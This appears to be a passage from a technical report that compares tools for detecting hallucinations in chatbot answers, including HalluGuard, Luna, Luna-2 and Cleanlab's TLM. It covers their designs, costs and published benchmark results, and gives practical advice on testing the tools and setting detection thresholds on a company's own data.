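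HalluGuard does a similar job with 4 billion parameters. Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (*HalluGuard*, 2025) built it from Qwen3-4B, an open model, using only synthetic training data. Llama 3.3 rewrote web documents in various styles and wrote one supported or hallucinated claim about each. A large and a small Qwen model then assessed every claim. After filtering, the researchers trained HalluGuard on 75,360 pairs of these assessments to prefer the large model's.

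HalluGuard takes a document and a single claim. It has no separate input for the customer's question, so a developer has to rewrite the lamp reply as a complete claim, such as "A customer can get a refund on a lamp bought in the sale a week ago." HalluGuard should return "hallucinated" with a justification that cites the sale exclusion. If the rewritten claim omits the sale, HalluGuard can make the same mistake as RAGAS.

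Users can turn off HalluGuard's reasoning to save time, but this lowered its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hallucinated and on grounded claims) from 75.7% to 67.6%. Bergeron and colleagues tested it only in English. They planned to release the model under Apache 2.0 once the paper was accepted, so it may not be available yet.

### Trained models that mark the unsupported words

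Galileo's first trained detector, Luna, estimates how well the context supports each token of a reply. Belyi, Friel and colleagues built it from a version of DeBERTa-large already trained for natural language inference (*Luna*, 2024). DeBERTa-large has 440 million parameters and reads text but doesn't generate it. Luna's training set had about 75,000 examples, roughly half about finance and only 4,000 about customer support. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku wrote the answers and GPT-4 Turbo labelled them, so Luna learned to reproduce GPT-4 Turbo's labels of what the context supports.

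Luna reads long documents in windows of 512 tokens, each of which contains the question, the reply and part of the context. If p_j^i is the support for token j in window i, then

p_j = max over i of p_j^i,

P(supported) = min over j of p_j,

P(hallucinated) = 1 − P(supported).

Each token's score is thus its highest support anywhere in the document, and the reply scores no higher than its least supported token. Suppose the short refund policy fits in one window, the lowest token score in the lamp reply's first sentence is 0.1, and every token in the second scores 0.9. Then P(supported) is 0.1 and P(hallucinated) is 0.9. Adding correct sentences about opening hours would not change these values, though it would change the RAGAS score.

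Taking the maximum over windows lets one sentence draw on facts from different pages, but it can also make the detector miss exceptions. Suppose the 30-day rule is on page 1 of a long policy and the sale exclusion is on page 20. The promise of a refund has a support score of 0.9 in the first window and 0.05 in the later one, and the formula keeps the 0.9. If the other tokens score at least as high, P(hallucinated) is only 0.1. Policies and contracts often put exceptions far from the rules they limit, so a buyer should test Luna-style detectors on such cases. Belyi and colleagues found that Luna's performance on legal contracts fell by about 32% when the context exceeded 16,000 tokens, though the drop may have other causes.

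Luna can process 16,000 tokens in under a second on an NVIDIA L4, a relatively modest data-centre GPU. Belyi and colleagues report that it costs 97% less than their GPT-3.5 judge. They also warn that Luna is too small to hold much general knowledge, so it depends on the retrieved documents.

LettuceDetect, an open-source detector from 2025, also classifies tokens and joins the unsupported ones into highlighted passages. In the lamp reply, it should mark "you can get a refund". It is based on ModernBERT, a newer model that can process much more text at once than fits in one of Luna's windows. Its training data is RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 model answers in which human experts marked the hallucinations.

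### Luna-2

*Luna-2* (Goel, Dsouza and colleagues, 2026) replaced Luna's token-by-token marking with one verdict on the whole reply. It uses language models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, mainly from the Llama family. All metrics share the same base model, and each adds an adapter, a set of extra weights about 3% of the base model's size. A company can therefore check replies for hallucinations, leaked personal data and other problems without running a separate model for each.

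For faithfulness, Luna-2 gets the question, the answer and the documents, with an instruction to reply "true" if the documents fully support the answer and "false" if not. It doesn't write out any reasoning. It computes a raw score s for each of the two words and converts them into a probability:

P(true) = exp(s_true) / [exp(s_true) + exp(s_false)].

If the lamp reply gets s_true = 1 and s_false = 3, P(true) is about 0.12. An operator can set a threshold on this number but can't tell from it which sentence is wrong.

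Goel and colleagues trained the faithfulness adapter on about 100,000 examples. Some came from customers' anonymised data with human labels. Others were synthetic, including good answers with inserted errors, and for some the labels came from a vote among several large models. A customer needs far fewer examples to adapt Luna-2 to its own material. Galileo recommends about 4,000, while Splunk's *Luna Studio*, a newer tuning tool that generates extra training data, needs at least 300 labelled rows, with 100 of each class.

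Galileo's figures for speed and price do not agree. For the 3-billion-parameter model on an A100 GPU with 2,000 tokens of input, Goel and colleagues report 200 milliseconds and Galileo's documentation reports 85. Server load may explain the gap, and either speed is fast enough to block a reply before the customer sees it. The documentation lists a price of $0.02 per million tokens, but Galileo's product page *Luna-2* lists $0.12. Goel and colleagues also give two prices for GPT-4.1 per 1,000 evaluations, $2.00 in their text and $3.60 in their cost table.

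At the paper's average of 1,250 tokens per evaluation, evaluating 100,000 replies a month would cost $2.50 to $15 with Luna-2 and $200 to $360 with GPT-4.1. Luna-2 is therefore 13 to 144 times cheaper, depending on which of Galileo's figures one uses. A company that runs Luna-2 on its own GPUs would also pay for their idle time, which would probably cost more than the tokens at this volume.

Splunk now also sells Eval-G1, another small model that returns a one-token verdict. Splunk's *Eval-G1 evaluation models* says a verdict takes about a third of a second and costs up to 98% less than a frontier judge's, but does not give the model's size or explain how Eval-G1 relates to Luna-2. Splunk argues that the model is trustworthy because the same input always gets the same verdict. Repeatable verdicts make testing easier, but a detector that misses the sale exclusion once will miss it every time.

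### Requirements and blind spots

All the faithfulness-only methods share the outdated-document problem, so the table lists a more specific blind spot where a method has one. It includes TLM for comparison. Users need to supply labelled data only where the table mentions it. "Judge model" means a language model that users can call through an API without their own hardware.

| Method | What the user needs | Works without retrieved documents? | Locates the error? | What it can miss by design |
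|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Context or conversation; judge model | Yes, from the conversation | In an explanation | Errors the judge also makes |
| G-Eval | Judge model; token probabilities for weighted grades | Yes, if the criteria allow | Not reliably | Errors its generated checks leave out |
| DeepEval hallucination metric | Context; judge model | No | Not reliably | Inventions that contradict nothing |
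| RAGAS faithfulness | Context; judge model | No | By statement, but only internally | Errors in how statements connect |
| ChainPoll | Judge model; context for adherence | Yes, in the correctness version | In an explanation | Errors the judge repeats |
| HHEM | Context; an ordinary processor for the open version | No | No | Errors that depend on the question, if the premise omits it |
| Lynx | Context; one or more GPUs | No | In its reasoning | False answers that match the document |
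| HalluGuard | Context; a complete claim; GPU | No | In its justification | Details lost in rewriting the reply as a claim |
| Luna | Context; GPU or hosted service | No | Yes, by word | Exceptions far from the rule they limit |
| LettuceDetect | Context; preferably a GPU | No | Yes, by word | Omissions, which leave no words to mark |
| Luna-2, for faithfulness | Context; enterprise contract; labelled data for tuning; GPU if self-hosted | No | No | False answers that match the document |
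| TLM | Original prompt; base model; token probabilities optional | Yes | In an optional explanation | Errors the base model repeats |

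## How to compare the detectors, and what published tests show

A detector's design shows which errors it can miss, but not how often it misses them. Cleanlab has published several tests comparing TLM with other methods. Knowing the company's argument makes these tests easier to judge.

### Cleanlab's case and the replies

Cleanlab objects to LLM-as-judge because the judge is itself an unreliable language model. The objection partly applies to TLM too, though TLM can also detect when its samples disagree. On Cleanlab's blog, Sardana accepts that simple judges can be surprisingly effective and that they improve as models do.

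Trained detectors learn from the mistakes of particular models, and later models may make different ones. Luna, for example, learned from answers by GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. Galileo addresses this by retraining Luna-2 on a customer's own labelled examples. This gives the customer more control over what counts as an error, but requires someone to label the examples.

TLM needs no retraining, and Cleanlab argues that it improves whenever its base model does. The TLM Lite experiment gives that claim some support, since GPT-4o was clearly better than GPT-4o mini at scoring answers on three of five datasets.

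Cleanlab also argues that faithfulness scores catch only some errors. The answer to one of its test questions is the yearly interest on $329.897 million of debt at 6.2%, or about $20.454 million. This has to be calculated, so looking for matching text in the document is not enough to check it. Cleanlab claims that TLM detects incorrect RAG answers with "3x greater precision" than faithfulness scores such as RAGAS, but that figure means little without a threshold and an error rate.

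TLM's rivals compete mainly on cost and speed. Luna-2 and HHEM each need only one small model, while TLM's default preset makes about ten calls to its base model. Cleanlab says TLM's default settings are not optimised for cost or delay, and that users can reduce both without losing accuracy on their own task. It gives no general figure for the saving, so a buyer would have to measure it.

### Cleanlab's tests on questions with one right answer

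Goh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically detecting LLM hallucinations with models like GPT-4o and Claude*, compared TLM with two cheaper methods: token probability and self-evaluation, in which the model judges its own answer on a scale from 1 to 5. The same model wrote and scored the answers, and every question had a known answer. The AUROC figures for the two OpenAI models were:

| Dataset | GPT-4o: token probability | GPT-4o: self-evaluation | GPT-4o: TLM | GPT-4o mini: token probability | GPT-4o mini: self-evaluation | GPT-4o mini: TLM |
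|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.640 | 0.574 | 0.817 | 0.715 | 0.678 | 0.809 |
| ARC | 0.815 | 0.686 | 0.850 | 0.754 | 0.719 | 0.867 |
| SVAMP | 0.612 | 0.589 | 0.788 | 0.863 | 0.838 | 0.933 |
| GSM8K | 0.424 | 0.504 | 0.659 | 0.729 | 0.886 | 0.913 |
| Diagnosis | 0.730 | 0.596 | 0.722 | 0.668 | 0.618 | 0.697 |

TLM came first in nine of the ten comparisons. In the tenth, Diagnosis with GPT-4o, token probability scored slightly higher. With Claude 3 Haiku, TLM scored between 0.619 and 0.855, while self-evaluation stayed close to chance, between 0.479 and 0.551.

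Cleanlab also measured accuracy after setting aside the 20% of answers with the lowest scores, which is closer to how a company would use a detector. On TriviaQA with GPT-4o, 5.2% of the remaining answers were wrong with TLM, compared with 10.2% with token probability and 11.0% with self-evaluation. On Diagnosis, about a quarter of the remaining answers were wrong with every method. On GSM8K with GPT-4o mini, accuracy was higher with self-evaluation (84.2%) than with TLM (82.1%), even though TLM had the higher AUROC. These results include exceptions to the claim that TLM is "consistently" better.

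TLM's AUROC was lower with GPT-4o than with GPT-4o mini on ARC, SVAMP and GSM8K. Each model was scoring its own answers here, so this doesn't contradict the TLM Lite result. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain may be harder to detect.

All three models are now more than two years old. Cleanlab says its findings also hold for reasoning models, but its FAQ gives no figures for them. Cleanlab has since published tests on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and on structured outputs, such as data extracted into fixed fields.

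### Cleanlab's RAG tests

Later in September 2024, Goh and colleagues tested TLM against RAGAS, G-Eval, DeepEval's hallucination metric and self-evaluation on four RAG datasets. All the methods used GPT-4o mini except RAGAS in its original settings. TLM came first on all four datasets. RAGAS faithfulness did fairly well on CovidQA, which has simple questions about research papers. On FinanceBench, most methods other than TLM and self-evaluation barely beat chance. Fixing RAGAS's missing scores there hardly improved its detection.

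In April 2025, Sardana compared TLM with HHEM, Lynx, a simple judge and Prometheus 2, an open model fine-tuned to grade answers as people would. TLM and the judge both used GPT-4o mini. TLM was first or joint first on all six datasets:

| Dataset | Material | Best detectors |
|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Hard questions about company reports | TLM and the judge |
| FinanceBench | Simpler questions about company filings | TLM and the judge |
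| ELI5 | Simplified explanations | Prometheus and TLM |
| PubMedQA | Medical abstracts | Prometheus and TLM |
| CovidQA | Covid-19 research papers | TLM, then Prometheus and the judge |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic on Wikipedia passages | TLM, then the judge |

On the two finance datasets, the judge was among the best methods using a single call to a cheap model, which matters for buyers. No detector did very well on ELI5. One ELI5 answer said nitrogen-fixing bacteria live on the roots of "plants like corn and wheat", but the context said legumes.

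Several design choices make TLM's lead hard to interpret. Both tests counted any incorrect answer as a hallucination. That suits a company whose customers only care whether an answer is right, but HHEM and Lynx are designed to check whether an answer is faithful to its source. If they pass an answer that accurately repeats an outdated document, these tests count it as a miss.

Both tests also left out HaluEval and RAGTruth, two parts of HaluBench, because the researchers had found many labelling errors in them. Removing bad labels is reasonable, but publishing the results with and without those datasets would have been better. Goh and colleagues ran RAGAS on RAGTruth and found that it failed to produce a score for only 0.7% of answers, but they reported no detection results for that dataset.

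Lynx was trained on four of the six datasets in the 2025 test, so Sardana scored it only on FinQA and ELI5 to avoid giving it an unfair advantage. This makes the overall averages misleading, because Lynx's average covers only these two datasets, which Sardana describes as more complex, while the other detectors' averages cover all six. Lynx should be compared with the others only on FinQA and ELI5.

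Neither test compared costs. The judge made one call and could give only five different scores, which produces many ties, while TLM made several calls and gave finer scores. In their earlier test, Goh and Zhang's team tried self-evaluation scales up to 10 and 100, which did worse. But nobody let the judge make as many calls as TLM, for example by averaging ten verdicts. Neither test included ChainPoll, which averages repeated verdicts and would have been a natural comparison, or any of Galileo's trained detectors.

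Cleanlab also had a commercial interest in the results of the 2025 test, which was not independent whether or not the company employed Sardana. The preprint names Sardana, affiliated with San Jose State University, as its only author. The version on Cleanlab's blog adds Jonas Mueller, a Cleanlab co-founder who also co-wrote the BSDetector paper. The test code is in Cleanlab's GitHub account, and the FinQA data is on its Hugging Face page.

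The rivals' own tests have the same problem. Patronus AI reported that Lynx beat GPT-4o on the company's own test set, HaluBench. Galileo reported that ChainPoll beat other methods on a collection of datasets it had put together, and Vectara reported that FaithJudge improved on existing detectors. Each company's method came out ahead. The tests also used different data and compared different methods, so their figures cannot be combined into one ranking.

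### Tests by outside researchers

Three studies from outside these companies test the kinds of score that TLM uses, but none tests TLM itself. One includes BSDetector, the 2023 method behind TLM, but today's TLM has different inputs, settings and ways of comparing samples.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) tested the scores in uqlm, CVS Health's free package. They took 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and generated 15 extra answers per question with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Scores based on sampling or token probabilities generally beat the judges. On SVAMP with Gemini, the best sampling score had an AUROC of 0.88 and the best judge 0.51, which is close to chance. The judges were at a disadvantage because they could reply only "correct", "incorrect" or "I am not sure", with no reasoning. Bouchard and Chauhan note that newer models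 or other prompts might do better.

The ranking of the uncertainty scores also changed with the dataset. The probability of the least likely token in an answer was one of the best scores on NQ-Open, a set of open-ended factual questions, but one of the worst on GSM8K. The non-contradiction score that BSDetector uses was among the stronger ones. A weighted combination of scores came first or second by AUROC on four of the six datasets.

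Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested 21 methods on trivia, maths and programming. The researchers, at Nanjing University, found that two methods called Deg and EigV did best overall. Both compare all the sampled answers with one another. Deg measures how similar each answer is to the rest, and EigV estimates how many different meanings the answers contain. BSDetector was in the third tier when models answered without reasoning first, but its results varied widely. These are some of the AUROC figures, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

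| Model and dataset | BSDetector | Deg | EigV |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, TriviaQA | 0.582 | 0.573 | 0.573 |
| DeepSeek-V3, GSM8K | 0.810 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, TriviaQA | 0.450 | 0.814 | 0.815 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 0.528 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | 0.760 | 0.757 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.372 | 0.518 | 0.520 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning first | 0.930 | 0.872 | 0.876 |

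The overall ranking covers only the Qwen and Llama models, which have between 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. On DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model in the study, BSDetector had a higher AUROC than Deg and EigV on all three datasets. However, all three methods scored below chance on programming, and Deg and EigV did better than BSDetector on some other measures for TriviaQA. Ou and colleagues suggest that methods using self-evaluation depend on how well a model can assess its own answers, which would explain BSDetector's poor results with the small Llama models. Companies usually run TLM on larger models, so the third-tier ranking is probably a poor guide to how it would perform for them.

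Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, compared choosing one score with learning to combine several. They used labelled answers to train simple classifiers on the scores. Across four GPT and Gemini models and nine datasets, the best combination beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings, though often by a small margin. On SimpleQA with GPT-4o, for example, AUROC rose from 0.838 to 0.874. The practical gain may be larger, because the researchers picked the best single score using the test data, which a company could not do.

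Some of the gains appeared with only 100 labelled answers. Combinations trained on one dataset usually worked on another of the same kind, losing at most 0.03 in AUROC. Chauhan and colleagues did not test transfer between subjects, such as from maths to trivia, or between language models. They mainly studied models answering without retrieved documents, so their results may not carry over to a RAG chatbot.

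### Testing detectors on one's own answers

Rankings depend on the questions and the model, so a company should test detectors on a random sample of its own chatbot's answers from real use, including the prompts and retrieved documents. Staff should label each answer for correctness and separately for faithfulness, without seeing any detector's score. Two people should label some of the same answers to check that they agree on what counts as wrong. Chauhan and colleagues used a language model to label most of their answers, but gave it the reference answers and had two people check 400 of its labels. The two people agreed with each other on 97.5% of the 400, and one agreed with the model on 98.8% and the other on 96.2%.

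The sample has to contain enough errors. If 5% of answers are wrong, 1,000 answers will contain about 50 errors. If a detector catches 40 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%, so the test can't distinguish it from one that catches 38. A sample of 100 answers would contain only about five errors, probably too few to train a combination of scores.

The company should run every detector on the same answers and compare their AUROCs. The test should include a cheap judge and, where available, token probability, because an expensive product has to beat them to be worth buying. The company should also count the answers for which each detector returns no score. When comparing the results with published figures, it should check whether precision and recall were calculated for correct answers or for errors. Bouchard and Chauhan calculate them for correct answers.

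The next step is to choose a threshold on one part of the sample and test it on the rest. Choosing and testing the threshold on the same answers makes a detector look better than it is. Chauhan and colleagues trained on 70% of their data, tested on the other 30%, and repeated this with 25 random splits.

The threshold also affects how many answers staff have to review. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a detector catches 80% of the errors but also flags 10% of the good answers. It will flag 40 wrong answers and 95 good ones, so about 70% of the flagged answers are false alarms, and ten errors still reach customers. This may be acceptable if staff review the flagged answers, since they check 135 instead of 1,000. Blocking all 135 would be much less acceptable.

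Whether the threshold is good depends on what each kind of mistake costs. The table below uses invented figures for the same 1,000 answers. Each review costs $2, and staff correct every error they see.

| Threshold | Errors caught | False alarms | Cost of reviews | Total cost if a missed error costs $50 | Total cost if a missed error costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 0 | $0 | $2,500 | $500 |
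| Low | 30 | 38 | $136 | $1,136 | $336 |
| Middle | 40 | 95 | $270 | $770 | $370 |
| High | 45 | 190 | $470 | $720 | $520 |

The high threshold is cheapest when a missed error costs $50, but when a missed error costs $10, the low threshold is cheapest and the high one costs more than having no detector.

The company should then add the price of the detector. At the token prices invented earlier, scoring 1,000 answers with TLM's default preset adds about $34 to the cost of producing them, which is small compared with the $270 for reviews. A free detector that caught the same errors would cost more overall if it raised more than 17 extra false alarms. The detector's price would matter much more for a chatbot with millions of answers and few reviews.

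The company should measure delay separately, using realistic prompts at busy times, because the slowest replies may matter more to customers than the average. It should repeat the whole test whenever it changes the chatbot's model, the detector's base model or the kind of documents the chatbot retrieves.
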